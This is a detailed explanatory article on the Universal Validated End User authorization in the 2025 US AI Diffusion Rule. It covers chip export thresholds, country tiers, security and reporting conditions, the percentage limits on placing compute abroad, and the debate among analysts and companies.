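# Universal Validated End User Status in the 2025 US AI Diffusion Framework

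## The authorization and the chip export rules around it

Universal Validated End User (UVEU) status was a US export authorization for companies that own the chips in large AI data centers. It would have let them receive advanced AI chips at their own data centers in almost any country without a separate government licence for each shipment. Only companies headquartered in the United States or one of 18 listed partners, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered there, could apply. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), commonly called the AI Diffusion Rule, created the status in January 2025. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The Bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) formally repealed the rule, effective November 19, 2026.

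The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces US export controls on civilian goods and on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. A BIS export licence permits a particular transaction, in which a named seller sends a stated quantity of a controlled item to a named recipient. Licence requirements also apply to reexports from one foreign country to another and to transfers between parties within a foreign country.

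US export controls also cover some goods made abroad. Nvidia designs its AI chips in California and has them made in Taiwan, but they are still covered because of the foreign direct product rule. Under that rule, a foreign-made chip needs US permission if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software, or if it comes from a plant that is itself such a product. The AI Diffusion Rule extended this requirement to chips bound for any country.

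### The covered chips and their measure

BIS sorts controlled goods into numbered classifications. The most important one here is 3A090.a, which covers chips that meet either of two tests. The first is a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800 or more. The second is a TPP of at least 1,600 combined with a performance density, which is TPP divided by the area of the chip, of at least 5.92. This second test covers smaller chips that pack a lot of computing power into their area. A related classification, 4A090.a, covers computers and circuit boards that contain such chips.

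The technical notes to the classification define TPP for a single chip as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate operations (multiply two numbers, add the result to a third), in trillions per second. The formula includes a factor of 2 because manufacturers' data sheets count the multiplication and the addition as two operations. Bit length is the size of the numbers the chip works on. If a chip handles several sizes, the rule uses the highest resulting figure.

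Nvidia's H100, the standard AI data center chip of 2023 and 2024, peaks at about 1,979 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers in its most powerful version, not counting a speedup for data with many zeros, which the regulations ignore. That is 989.5 MacTOPS, so its TPP is 2 × 989.5 × 8 = 15,832, about 3.3 times the 4,800 threshold. On 16-bit numbers, the chip runs at half the speed but the bit length doubles, so the TPP is the same. A fleet's TPP is the sum of its chips' TPPs, so the rule could state limits for companies and countries in one unit without naming any product. Dividing a limit by 15,832 gives the equivalent number of H100s, though it would take fewer newer, faster chips to reach the same limit.

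An exception called Advanced Computing Authorized let exporters ship chips not designed or marketed for data centers, such as high-end gaming cards, to most of the world without a licence, even if the chips met the TPP threshold for control.

### Approving the buyer instead of the shipment

UVEU status grew out of the older validated end user (VEU) programme. Under that programme, BIS examines a company in advance and places it on a published list, and suppliers can then send it eligible goods without applying for a licence each time. The general version covers only recipients in China and India. In October 2024 BIS added a version for data centers, the Data Center VEU, open in countries where advanced chips already needed a licence, except those under arms embargoes. Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that operators might have to give BIS detailed information about their customers,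 security measures and compliance procedures, and that the host country would have to assure the US government that the technology would be safe there.

Three months later BIS split this programme in two. The January rule extended the licence requirement to the whole world, so the programme now had to serve two different kinds of applicant. BIS had concluded that US AI developers might need to build large clusters abroad, and it created the universal form for American or allied cloud companies with sites in many countries. One universal approval covered all permitted countries. BIS created National Validated End User (NVEU) status for companies, often from outside the allied group, that wanted to build in one particular country. It covered one company in one country, up to a fixed ceiling on installed computing power.

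Divided ownership of data centers complicated both forms. In its FAQ, *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the Bureau of Industry and Security acknowledged that one company may own the building, another may own the chips inside it, and others may handle physical or digital security. The agency made the owner of the chips the applicant. If a different company operated the chips, it needed its own validated status, according to the regulatory text reproduced in *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an entry in AGORA, an archive of AI laws and policies.

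### A worldwide requirement and three groups of countries

Before 2025, BIS required licences for advanced chips going to certain groups of countries, including China, Russia and much of the Middle East. It also required them for chips going to companies headquartered in the arms-embargoed countries in those groups, wherever the companies operated. The AI Diffusion Rule required a licence for covered chips going to any country, including Canada and Britain, and then relaxed the requirement depending on the destination and the buyer's nationality.

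The most favoured group consisted of the 19 places listed in supplement no. 5(a) to part 740 of the regulations. These were the United States, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Australia, New Zealand, the United Kingdom, Ireland, France, Germany, Belgium, the Netherlands, Italy, Spain, Denmark, Norway, Sweden and Finland. BIS described them as places whose governments had taken measures against diversion (the rerouting of goods to forbidden buyers) and where firms could be expected to use advanced AI in ways that served shared security interests. The least favoured group was Macau and the countries in Country Group D:5, the regulations' list of arms-embargoed destinations, which includes China and Russia. BIS left its strict treatment of this group unchanged. The middle group contained everywhere else, including some close American partners such as India, Israel, Poland, Singapore, Switzerland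 and the United Arab Emirates.

Commentators soon called the groups Tier 1, Tier 2 and Tier 3, and *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, refers to "T1" and "T2" nations. The regulatory text does not use the word "tier" and identifies each group by its list. The labels can mislead because treatment under the rule depended on where a company had its headquarters as well as where the chips would be located, so a Chinese company's subsidiary in Germany was not treated as a German company.

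### The routes to a buyer

The rules were easiest for a Tier 1 company buying chips for use in a Tier 1 country. An exception called Artificial Intelligence Authorization (AIA) let it receive them without a licence if its ultimate parent was also from Tier 1. The buyer signed a one-time certificate promising not to pass the chips to prohibited users or to companies from outside Tier 1, and not to let such companies rent them to train the most advanced models. The seller had to forward the certificate to BIS only if the buyer's purchases under the exception reached 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

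The Low Processing Performance exception covered small orders everywhere outside Tier 3. It allowed each buyer up to 26.9 million TPP per calendar year, about 1,700 H100s. The AGORA text defines the buyer as the ultimate parent that owns the chips and counts shipments from all sellers together, so a large group could not increase its quota by ordering through subsidiaries or from several suppliers. Chips shipped under this exception did not count against any country's total.

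Larger orders for Tier 2 countries needed a licence and were subject to the country allocation. For 2025 to 2027, BIS set a ceiling of 790 million TPP, or about 49,900 H100s, on the covered chips it would license to each Tier 2 country, regardless of the country's size. BIS would presume approval for licences up to the ceiling and had a policy of denying those beyond it. A government that gave Washington suitable assurances could have its ceiling raised by as much as 100 percent, to roughly 99,800 H100s, but no country was listed as having done so when the rule came out. Chips exported before 2025 did not count toward the ceiling.

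Companies with validated status skipped this queue. Chips going to an NVEU counted against that company's own ceiling in the country. Chips going to a UVEU counted against no country's allocation, though percentage limits capped how much of its total computing power the company could place outside Tier 1. The US Census Bureau, which collects export declarations, assigned the filing code C76 to UVEU shipments and C77 to NVEU shipments in its notice *NEW BIS LICENSE TYPES C76*.

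### A cloud company without the status

An American cloud company that wanted to put 30,000 H100s in a data center in Brazil would have needed licences. The AIA exception would not have applied, since Brazil was outside Tier 1. The small-order exception would have allowed the entire corporate group only 1,700 chips a year, shared among all the Tier 2 countries where it was building.

Each application had to cover a single country, state the total TPP and include a purchase order or equivalent contract. BIS would generally license no more than the quantity ordered. The licence would normally last one year, compared with four for most export licences, so a data center filled in stages could need several. A project in Brazil with 30,000 H100s would have used 475 million TPP, about 60 percent of what BIS would license to the country over three years. That would have left about 19,900 H100s' worth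 for all other licensed buyers there.

It is unclear how firmly that ceiling bound a Tier 1 company. One provision in the AGORA text grants a presumption of approval to applications for companies headquartered in Tier 1, with no limit on quantity. The next puts exports to a Tier 2 country under the allocation. An American company building in Brazil fits both. In its published answers, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said that anything licensed to a company without validated status counts against the host country's allocation, but it did not say what would happen to such a company once the allocation was gone. The agency's announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), described a policy of denial at that point and mentioned no exception for Tier 1 companies. A company planning a billion-dollar site would probably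 have had to assume that this policy applied to it.

A Tier 1 company could also have applied for NVEU status, but it would have needed a separate approval for each country, each with its own ceiling, and the US and the host country might have had to negotiate first. For a firm building in ten Tier 2 countries, UVEU status would have replaced ten such approvals with one.

### BIS's reasons and the timetable

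BIS argued that advanced AI models could help people develop chemical or biological weapons, carry out cyberattacks and run mass surveillance. Earlier chip controls had tried to keep even small numbers of chips from particular countries. The new rule targeted large numbers of chips going to any country, because training the most advanced models takes large clusters, which are physical and which a government can therefore hope to track. BIS pointed to public reporting that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries where no licence was needed. A worldwide licence requirement would let BIS see where the chips went and attach conditions to their use.

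The agency also gave reasons against keeping the chips in the United States. It argued that foreign users would find valuable applications that American firms would miss, and that US developers might need clusters and stored models abroad to serve customers well. UVEU status addressed the second reason fairly directly by letting trusted companies build overseas under BIS conditions.

As well as chips, the rule controlled the weights of some AI models, under a new classification, 4E091. Weights are the numerical parameters a model learns in training, so anyone who steals them can copy the model without training it again. The control covered unpublished weights of models trained with 10^26 or more computational operations, except models less powerful than the best open-weight model. The effective threshold would therefore have risen as open models improved. Sending controlled weights to any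 country required a licence, and BIS would presume to deny one to companies headquartered outside Tier 1. Under the AIA exception, Tier 1 companies could store the weights abroad without a licence, in facilities that were outside Tier 3 and met set security standards. The rule put no new restriction on using a model over the internet.

The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, a week before the Biden administration left office, and appeared in the Federal Register two days later. Companies could use the new exceptions and apply for validated status immediately, but did not have to comply with the rule until May 15, 2025. Public comments were due the same day. Validated companies had until January 15, 2026 to meet three paragraphs of the security conditions, which covered baseline protection of chips and data, AI-specific cybersecurity and staff vetting.

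## How a company qualified and what it had to do

The American cloud company that wanted 30,000 H100s in Brazil could have avoided the licence queue by becoming a UVEU. Section 748.15 of the export regulations explains how to apply. BIS's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* sets conditions in 19 numbered paragraphs, covering a validated company's owners, suppliers, buildings, staff, customers and records. Most also applied to NVEUs, but two applied only to UVEUs: the notice required for moving chips between countries, and the percentage limits on computing power abroad.

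### The application

The owner of the chips sent BIS a written request that listed the items it wanted by export classification and certified that it would follow the guidelines in supplement no. 10. The company had to provide every name under which it did business and a physical address, not just a post office box. According to the regulatory text in AGORA, it also had to describe any business or corporate relationship with the governments or militaries of Tier 3 countries, its plan for keeping Chinese equipment out of the data center, and its export compliance training.

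Unlike UVEU applicants, NVEU applicants also had to give BIS a list of current and potential customers and explain how they would check that chips had stayed in the approved country, for example by timing signals to nearby secure servers. BIS would therefore have depended mostly on a UVEU's own reports, and on any inspections BIS carried out, to know where the UVEU's chips were.

Suppose the cloud company rented its building in Brazil and the landlord employed the guards. The company could not certify to the guard condition by itself, so it would have named the landlord in its application and attached the landlord's signed certification. A separate operator of the chips needed its own UVEU status, not just a signed certification, so an independent Brazilian firm could not have run the chips for an American owner under this authorization.

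According to BIS's *Validated End User Program FAQs*, a committee of officials from several US agencies reviews applications to the programme. It decides whether the company is a reliable recipient, whether it meets the criteria, and which of its facilities may receive which items. BIS was to decide complete UVEU applications within 30 days "as appropriate", which made the deadline more a target than a guarantee. When granting the original application, BIS could not add conditions beyond those in supplement no. 10, though it could for an NVEU, depending on the country. A company whose application failed could still apply for ordinary licences.

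### Notice of new sites and transfers

An approved company had to notify BIS of the address 180 days before first shipping chips to a data center in a new location. Much of this period could have passed during construction if the building was new, so the wait would have mattered more to a company leasing space in a finished building.

A UVEU also had to give BIS 60 days' notice before moving chips between countries, or before building or installing a data center in a country it had not previously mentioned to BIS. BIS could then require licences for the transfer or set additional conditions for entering the country. The promise of no extra conditions therefore covered only the original application, so a company planning to expand over several years could not be sure what conditions it would face in countries it added later.

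The company could use the chips only at its own facilities in authorized places. It could move them between its authorized sites but needed separate permission to resell them or send them to anyone else.

### Owners, partners and suppliers

BIS wanted to keep out companies over which China or another Tier 3 country had leverage. The applicant, its parents and its subsidiaries could not have ties to the militaries and military-intelligence services that the regulations restrict, and a research agreement counted as a tie. The rule also covered the group's employees in their professional capacities, so a company with thousands of researchers would have had to know a good deal about their collaborators.

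The company also had to show that no foreign ownership, control or influence connected it to a Tier 3 country. BIS took this test from the manual the US government uses for contractors that handle classified information. BIS added other factors, such as the company's finances, counterintelligence concerns about its managers and owners, and any record of unauthorized technology transfer.

Validated companies had to report shares or debts held by Tier 3 companies and by parties on certain US restricted lists. For a company whose shares traded mainly on a Tier 1 exchange, BIS exempted investments below 1 percent or $1 million, whichever was lower. For any company worth more than $100 million, the lower limit was $1 million, which is 0.00005 percent of the shares in a company worth $2 trillion. Investors often hold shares through brokers and funds, so a large listed company would probably have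 struggled to identify every reportable holding. The rule also added together the holdings of affiliated investors, and those of different agencies of the same Tier 3 government, which made the task harder.

A company had to tell the US government about joint ventures and other cooperation with Tier 3 companies, but these were not forbidden outright. The requirement would have affected Amazon and Microsoft, two of the most likely applicants, because they offered cloud services in China through Chinese partners.

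The conditions on suppliers were stricter. The company had to show that it had eliminated its dependence on advanced chips and advanced networking equipment from companies headquartered in Tier 3 countries. It had to show the same for equipment and services that the Federal Communications Commission lists as security risks, including some from Huawei and ZTE. BIS did not limit these conditions to the data centers that would receive chips under the authorization, so they may have applied to equipment elsewhere in the group.

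A UVEU also had to follow the Treasury Department's outbound investment rules as if it were a US person, wherever it was based. These rules bar US persons from making some investments in Chinese semiconductor, quantum computing and AI companies, and require them to report others. A Japanese cloud company, for example, would have had to follow the same rules as an American company when investing in Chinese AI firms, and send the paperwork to BIS.

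### FedRAMP High and the data center

The main security condition was that data centers comply with NIST 800-53 at a level consistent with FedRAMP High. NIST 800-53 is the National Institute of Standards and Technology's catalogue of security controls, which cover such things as who may log in, what the system records, how the operator backs up data and how it responds to a break-in. FedRAMP, the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program, is the US government's system for approving cloud services for federal agencies. High is its strictest level for unclassified data, meant for systems whose failure or compromise could do severe or catastrophic harm, and it uses roughly 400 of the NIST controls.

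The catalogue leaves some details for each organization to fill in, but FedRAMP sets many of them itself. For example, one control requires an operator to report the results of its security assessments to people it chooses, and FedRAMP's *Rev5 Control Guidance* specifies that these must include FedRAMP and the operator's customer agencies. This requirement fits poorly with a commercial data center in Brazil that has no US agencies as customers. BIS asked for compliance in a form "certified as appropriate" for its own conditions rather than a FedRAMP authorization, so there was presumably some room to adapt the controls.

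BIS added nine controls from the catalogue, including break-in attempts by hired testers and a permanent security operations center. An outside assessor had to attest to compliance every year. The assessor had to be recognized by FedRAMP and to have already certified a cloud provider at the High level, which would have narrowed the choice of firms, especially for sites far from the United States.

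Amazon, Microsoft and Google already had FedRAMP High authorizations for some cloud services in the United States, so they had experience with the controls and the assessors. They would still have had to bring their foreign sites up to the same standard. A smaller company that had never sold to the US government would have had much more work to do.

The buildings themselves had to meet several specific requirements:

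- no windows in the server core areas;
- a guard patrol at all hours, or a perimeter intrusion detection system with a response within 15 minutes;
- three sections of a Defense Department construction standard for rooms that hold classified intelligence;
- hardware and software to detect and defeat tampering.

The company also needed procedures to address and prevent the seizure of chips, but BIS did not explain what these should be. Guards can stop thieves but can do little against a host government's police, so the company's realistic options in that case would probably have been to disable the chips or erase the data on them.

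FedRAMP High alone seems a modest defence against a foreign intelligence service, since it is a standard for unclassified data. The full set of conditions was considerably stronger because it also included tamper detection, staff vetting and special protection for model weights. However, none of these conditions applied until January 15, 2026, so a company that certified earlier was partly promising future compliance. For example, a company that applied on January 15, 2025, was approved in 30 days and gave notice of a new site on the day of approval could have begun sending chips there on August 13, five months before the deadline.

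### Shipments and staff

Chips are easier to steal in transit than from a guarded building. The company had to agree on a shipment security plan with its chip supplier, use vetted carriers, record who held the chips at each stage, and inspect them on arrival. It had 30 days to report any theft, loss or tampering. At the end of the chips' life, it had to wipe and dispose of them in a way others could verify.

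The company also needed a plan for vetting everyone with access to the data center or its systems. It had to screen people who could enter without an escort against US sanctions lists, and was to exclude any who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a Tier 3 country, or for a party on certain US restricted lists. People who had worked for other Tier 3 companies were not automatically excluded, but needed further vetting for continuing ties or obligations. BIS based these checks on employment history and did not make nationality a ground for exclusion.

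Employment histories are often hard to check abroad. A data center in Southeast Asia might hire many technicians who had worked for Chinese telecom or cloud companies, and some of those former employers might not answer questions honestly. The company also had to run an insider-threat program (a system for detecting employees who might steal or commit sabotage) that followed guidance from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, which would have caught some problems that the initial vetting missed.

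### Protecting model weights

As under the AIA exception, a UVEU could store controlled model weights in Tier 2 data centers that met the security standards. It had to keep the weights on devices that no other organization used. This had a cost, because cloud companies usually save money by sharing machines among customers, though a server running a very large model may have little room for other work anyway.

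BIS also limited how fast information could leave the devices. For every interface that gave direct or indirect access to the weights, the company had to determine the output rate needed for the interface's legitimate purpose, cap the rate at that level, and monitor it. If the permitted rate would let someone extract the weights within six months, the company could offer access only through a narrow, well-defined interface, such as one that takes questions and returns the model's answers. It also had to review that interface thoroughly for ways to extract the model.

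As an illustration, a model with a trillion parameters stored at 16 bits each takes up 2 trillion bytes. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so copying the model in that time takes a steady

2,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 15,800,000 seconds ≈ 127,000 bytes per second.

An ordinary home internet connection can carry that much, so nearly any general-purpose connection to the weights would have fallen under the stricter rule. A busy chatbot service might send out more text than this, but it sends answers rather than the weights, and BIS allowed such interfaces. Very large models were easier to protect by this method because they take longer to copy.

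None of this stopped a company from publishing weights on purpose. BIS expressly exempted intentional publication of weights, data and code.

### Limits on training and use

Without BIS's permission, neither a UVEU nor any company in its group could train a controlled model, even in part, outside Tier 1. They could not, for example, split one training run between Ohio and Brazil. The group also could not rent out computing power, even in the United States, to a customer headquartered outside Tier 1 for training such a model.

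Cloud providers can see how many chips a customer rents and for how long, but often not what the customer is computing. The control started at 10^26 operations, which would take 10,000 H100s about 290 days at 40 percent of their peak speed on 16-bit numbers. A provider would notice a single rental of that size, but it would have much more trouble detecting a customer who divided the work among several providers.

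The rule allowed fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, with up to 25 percent of the operations used to train the original. For a model trained with 10^26 operations, that is 2.5 × 10^25, which would take the same 10,000 chips about 73 days. This is much more than a company would need to adapt a model to a local language or industry. BIS did not say whether several rounds of fine-tuning counted together toward the limit. If each round counted separately, a company could have done much more training abroad in stages.

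BIS did not restrict inference, which means running a trained model to answer users. A UVEU could sell access to its models and rent out chips for inference to customers outside Tier 1. BIS would restrict this only if it put equivalent restrictions on computing in the United States. A UVEU's data center in Brazil, for example, could therefore have served any advanced model the company was allowed to store there, which was probably the main commercial reason to build it.

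The company also had to ensure that controlled items did not support Tier 3 militaries or intelligence services, or human rights abuses such as unlawful surveillance and censorship. It had to screen its customers for these uses but did not have to give BIS a customer list.

### Reports, audits and revocation

The rule's two sets of reporting dates are for different reports, though they can look like a mistake. A UVEU would have filed four reports a year, two of each kind. Under section 748.15, as AGORA reproduces it, the company had to report its inventory of items received through the authorization and when it received them. The report for January to June was due on July 15, and the one for July to December on January 15. Under paragraph 10 of supplement no. 10, the company also had to give BIS a facility-by-facility account of its entire corporate group's advanced chips each February 1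 and August 1. BIS needed these group-wide figures to check the percentage limits on computing power abroad. The February and August dates were still in BIS's text in August 2026, and the Federal Register record for the rule, issued by BIS (2025), listed no corrections as of July 2026.

Paragraph 10 seems to contain a drafting error. It requires the company to report the chips installed in all data centers except those in Tier 3 and in "countries not listed" in Tier 1. Read literally, this leaves out Tier 2, where BIS had the most reason to count chips. The next clause requires a breakdown of the group's total computing power everywhere outside Tier 3, including chips not yet installed, so BIS would have received figures for Tier 2 anyway. The company also had to account for chips it had lost, damaged, moved or resold.

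The company had to keep records for five years, tell BIS whenever it failed to meet a condition, and cooperate with audits of its records and facilities. BIS could revoke the status in one country or worldwide, refuse the company export licences and impose other penalties. With worldwide revocation, one breach could have stopped deliveries to a company's sites in every country. BIS did not say in these conditions what would happen to chips the company had already installed.

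BIS could also withdraw a UVEU's ability to operate in a country if either the US or the host government ended an arrangement between them on validated data centers, even if the company had done nothing wrong.

### Whether BIS approved any company

BIS publishes the names of validated end users in supplement no. 7 to part 748. The AI Diffusion Rule added no company to that list, so no company held the status when it began. Under the 30-day target, BIS could have approved a company in the spring of 2025, but companies had limited reason to hurry before the May 15 compliance date. Two days before that date, BIS announced that its officials would not enforce the rule, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025).

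The guidelines remained in the regulations after that. BIS's *Applications (Classification, Advisory, and License) and Documentation* still included them as supplement no. 10 in July 2026. By then, the status had lost most of its value in countries for which only the unenforced rule required a licence. It remains unclear whether any company applied for or received it. The absence of a UVEU from BIS's published list would not completely rule out a grant, because a company could use its approval letter before the agency updated the list.

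## The limits on where computing power could be placed

A UVEU had no fixed ceiling on the number of chips it could send abroad. BIS instead limited the share of its computing power that it could place outside the most trusted countries. Paragraph 6 of supplement no. 10, which AGORA reproduces, sets three limits:

- at most 25 percent of the company's total AI computing power outside Tier 1;
- at most 7 percent in any one country outside Tier 1;
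- for companies headquartered in the United States only, at most 50 percent outside the United States.

A French cloud company with UVEU status could have kept all its chips in France, while an American one would have had to keep at least half of its computing power in the United States. This requirement applied only to American companies with the status. An American company without it could have put 80 percent of its chips in Norway under the AIA exception, so by becoming a UVEU it would have given up some freedom within Tier 1.

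The total was the combined TPP of all covered chips that the company, its parents and its subsidiaries owned anywhere. A chip counted if it met the threshold, regardless of who made it or what it was used for, so Google's own chip designs and chips running accounting software were not exempt. The limits applied to chips a company would "transfer or install", so chips stored in a warehouse in Malaysia seem to have counted before anyone switched them on.

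BIS measured the 50 percent limit on the reporting dates of February 1 and August 1. An American company could therefore have gone over 50 percent by opening a site in Germany in March, as long as it was back under by August 1. The sentence setting the 25 and 7 percent limits does not mention dates. BIS may have meant the same dates for all three limits, but on a literal reading, the other two applied whenever the company shipped or installed chips.

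Paragraph 6 covers entities "headquartered in" Tier 1, but a company could also qualify for UVEU status through its ultimate parent, so an American company's Singapore subsidiary might have argued that the limits did not apply to it. BIS would probably have rejected this argument, because section 748.15 applies the limits to UVEUs generally.

### Two example fleets

Suppose an American company owns 1,000,000 H100-equivalents, about 15.8 billion TPP. It would have to keep at least 500,000 in the United States. It could place at most 250,000 outside Tier 1, with at most 70,000 in any one country there. If it kept exactly 500,000 in the United States and placed the full 250,000 outside Tier 1, the remaining 250,000 would be in the 18 partner countries.

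A company would need at least four countries to use the full 25 percent. Three countries at the 7 percent limit would hold 21 percent, or 210,000 H100-equivalents, leaving 40,000 for a fourth.

Ken Glueck (2025), an executive vice president of Oracle, did the same division in *America Last?* and concluded that the limit effectively shrank 143 Tier 2 countries to three and a half. This is wrong because 3.57 is the minimum number of countries needed to use the whole allowance, not the maximum. A company could also have put about 1,750 H100-equivalents in each of the 143 countries. It might well have preferred a few large sites, but the 7 percent limit would have pushed it to build in more countries.

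If the company owned only 100,000 H100-equivalents, it could place up to 25,000 outside Tier 1, with no more than 7,000 in any one country. The cloud company that wanted 30,000 H100s in Brazil would have needed about 429,000 in total, including those in Brazil. Adding chips in Brazil would have raised its total, but the 7 percent limit allowed only 7 chips there for every 93 elsewhere, so each extra chip in Brazil would have required about 13 more in other countries.

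### Comparison with NVEU status and the country allocation

BIS set the NVEU ceilings to rise on a schedule. The table converts each ceiling into H100-equivalents and shows the total fleet a UVEU would have needed for 7 percent of it to equal that ceiling.

| Period | NVEU ceiling (million TPP) | H100-equivalents | UVEU fleet needed to match |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 2025 Q1 | 633 | 40,000 | 571,000 |
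| 2025 Q2 | 949.5 | 60,000 | 857,000 |
| 2025 Q3 | 1,266 | 80,000 | 1.14 million |
| 2025 Q4 | 1,582.5 | 100,000 | 1.43 million |
| 2026 Q1 | 1,899 | 120,000 | 1.71 million |
| 2026 Q2 | 2,690.25 | 170,000 | 2.43 million |
| 2026 Q3 | 3,481.5 | 220,000 | 3.14 million |
| 2026 Q4 | 4,272.75 | 270,000 | 3.86 million |
| 2027 | 5,064 | 320,000 | 4.57 million |

The ceilings were cumulative, so an NVEU with 100,000 H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 could add only about 20,000 in the next quarter. Chips that failed, or that the company moved or sold, no longer counted toward the ceiling.

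The country allocation of about 49,900 H100-equivalents was 7 percent of a fleet of about 713,000. A UVEU with a larger fleet could have put more chips in a Tier 2 country than BIS would normally license to all other buyers there over three years. Mark Zuckerberg said in January 2024 that Meta would have computing power equal to almost 600,000 H100s by the end of that year, and 7 percent of that is about 42,000.

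The regulatory text expressly excludes NVEU chips from the country allocation but has no such sentence for UVEU chips. However, BIS counted only the TPP it "licensed to each destination", and UVEUs received their chips without a licence. Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025) also read the rule as excluding both NVEU and UVEU chips in *2025 AI Diffusion Export Controls*, an analysis for the semiconductor research firm SemiAnalysis.

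A Tier 1 company that found 7 percent too little could have applied for NVEU status instead. In 2027, the company with 100,000 H100-equivalents could have put up to 7,000 in Malaysia as a UVEU, while its ceiling there as an NVEU would have been 320,000.

A company probably could not have combined UVEU and NVEU status to get around the 7 percent limit. Paragraph 6 counts all of the group's covered chips, with no exception for those it received as an NVEU. Giving the NVEU status to a subsidiary would not have helped either, because the parent's total included the subsidiary's chips. A company with one very large foreign project might therefore have done better without UVEU status.

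### Whether the limits would have mattered in practice

The 50 and 25 percent limits were probably loose for the biggest American cloud companies. Patel and colleagues used their own tracking of individual data centers to estimate that every major US cloud company would have well over half its computing power in the United States for the next few years. They also put these companies safely above the required 75 percent in Tier 1.

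CSIS gave similar figures for the whole industry, with over 50 percent of AI data center capacity in the United States and over 75 percent in Tier 1. These came from SemiAnalysis, so they are not independent confirmation. They also measure the capacity of buildings, while the limits applied to each company's chips. Some companies could exceed the limits even if the industry as a whole was well within them.

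Lennart Heim, a researcher at RAND, argued that BIS had set the limits with the existing distribution of computing power in mind. In a discussion published as ChinaTalk's *AI Diffusion Export Controls*, he said the government surely knew that more than 75 percent of AI computing power was already in Tier 1 and more than 50 percent was in the United States. He thought the aim was to keep it that way, even if wealthy governments offered companies a lot of money to build elsewhere. His paper *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* (Heim, 2025) treated computing power as something the United States could use to shape how AI spread globally.

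If that was the aim, a limit that affected no one in 2025 could still have worked as intended later. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes supporters of the rule arguing that the limits would have little immediate effect but would steer future construction. Their effect on that construction would have depended partly on electricity. Patel and colleagues noted that power shortages were slowing growth in the United States and that foreign developers were offering huge sites as an alternative, including a proposed 4.75-gigawatt campus in Brazil. If a single UVEU had filled that campus with the same mix of chips it used elsewhere, the company would have needed about 68 gigawatts of capacity worldwide to stay within the 7 percent limit.

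The 7 percent limit was much tighter, especially in Malaysia. CSIS, again using SemiAnalysis data, put the country's data center capacity at 100 megawatts in 2023 and projected about 3.5 gigawatts by 2027, nearly half of it for the most advanced Nvidia chips. For UVEUs alone to fill 1.75 gigawatts there, with the same mix of chips as elsewhere, they would have needed a combined 25 gigawatts worldwide, compared with Meta's entire capacity of about 3 gigawatts at the beginning of 2024.

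Patel and colleagues found that Microsoft's planned investments in Malaysia would put it "right up against the line", so it could not take over much of the capacity that other companies might have to abandon. They judged Oracle to be far over the limits. CSIS judged that Oracle's planned $6.5 billion investment in Malaysia would probably take it over the 7 percent limit.

A rough calculation supports this. CSIS estimated that 50,000 H100s would cost $1.25 billion, or $25,000 each. At that price, Oracle could have bought 52,000 H100s with only a fifth of the $6.5 billion, and it would have needed about 743,000 in total to keep them all in Malaysia. That was a lot for a company with a much smaller cloud business than Amazon, Microsoft or Google. Oracle was also a partner in Stargate, a large US data center project announced in January 2025, and any chips it owned there would have raised its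 limit in Malaysia. CSIS thought Oracle could in theory solve the problem by expanding in Tier 1, but only with a lot of new investment.

Oracle therefore had a strong commercial reason to oppose the rule. Its arguments may still be right, but its predictions of harm warrant some caution. On ChinaTalk, Heim questioned whether companies were protesting because of real losses or because a change of administration gave them a chance to get rid of the rule.

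### The advantage of size

Patel and colleagues argued that the rule was in effect regulatory capture by Microsoft, Amazon and Google, serving their interests at their competitors' expense. The percentage limits did favour large companies. A UVEU had to own about 286,000 H100-equivalents before it could put 20,000 in one Tier 2 country, so a smaller UVEU could not serve a customer who needed that many there.

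UVEUs also had a large advantage over local companies. The Diplomat's *The US AI Diffusion Framework* (2025) pointed out that the country allocation would limit most countries to a fraction of the computing power of one top American company. Local companies could get more as NVEUs, but the application was harder.

CSIS expected this to affect who filled new data centers. The owner of a building in Malaysia might have large loans to repay and no time to wait for NVEU approval, so it would probably lease the space to an American cloud company that could get chips immediately. Local customers would then build their software around that company's services, and switching later would be expensive.

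But the 7 percent limit also restricted the big companies. CSIS noted that the limit made Tier 2 data centers less certain of finding large clients. Without it, Microsoft could have taken over more of the Malaysian market. So the big American companies' main advantage over local ones came from UVEU status itself, and the limits reduced that advantage. The limits did help the big companies against smaller Tier 1 competitors with the same status.

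Jordan Schneider, ChinaTalk's host, observed that Google, Amazon and Microsoft did not support the rule, even though it could have removed many of their competitors. They may still have stood to gain from it, but their lack of support is some evidence against the claim of regulatory capture, which holds that BIS wrote the rule for them. Patel and colleagues themselves expected most of the largest newer AI cloud companies, such as CoreWeave, to be unaffected because they could expand in Tier 1 and get licences for Tier 2.

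The case for the limits was that American companies could keep making large investments in most of the world while most computing power stayed in the United States and its closest partners (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The amount a company could place abroad also grew with its total computing power. If the fleet of 1,000,000 H100-equivalents doubled, its limit in Malaysia would double to 140,000.

BIS already prohibited UVEUs from training controlled models outside Tier 1. The limits were not needed to prevent such training if companies obeyed the rule, but they left less computing power in Tier 2 for anyone who wanted to break it. They also reduced how much a company could lose if a host government seized its chips or threatened to.

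Glueck's best objection is to using percentages at all. He argued that whether a certain number of chips in a country is a security problem doesn't depend on how many chips a company uses for games or business software in the United States. This seems right if the danger comes from the absolute amount of computing power in the country. Percentages make more sense if the concern is the country's share of the world's computing power, which is closer to Heim's account of the aim.

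The percentage limits applied to each company separately, so they did not cap any country's total. Five UVEUs with 1,000,000 H100-equivalents each could together have put 350,000 in Malaysia, about seven times the country allocation. BIS could have intervened by imposing licence requirements or extra conditions.

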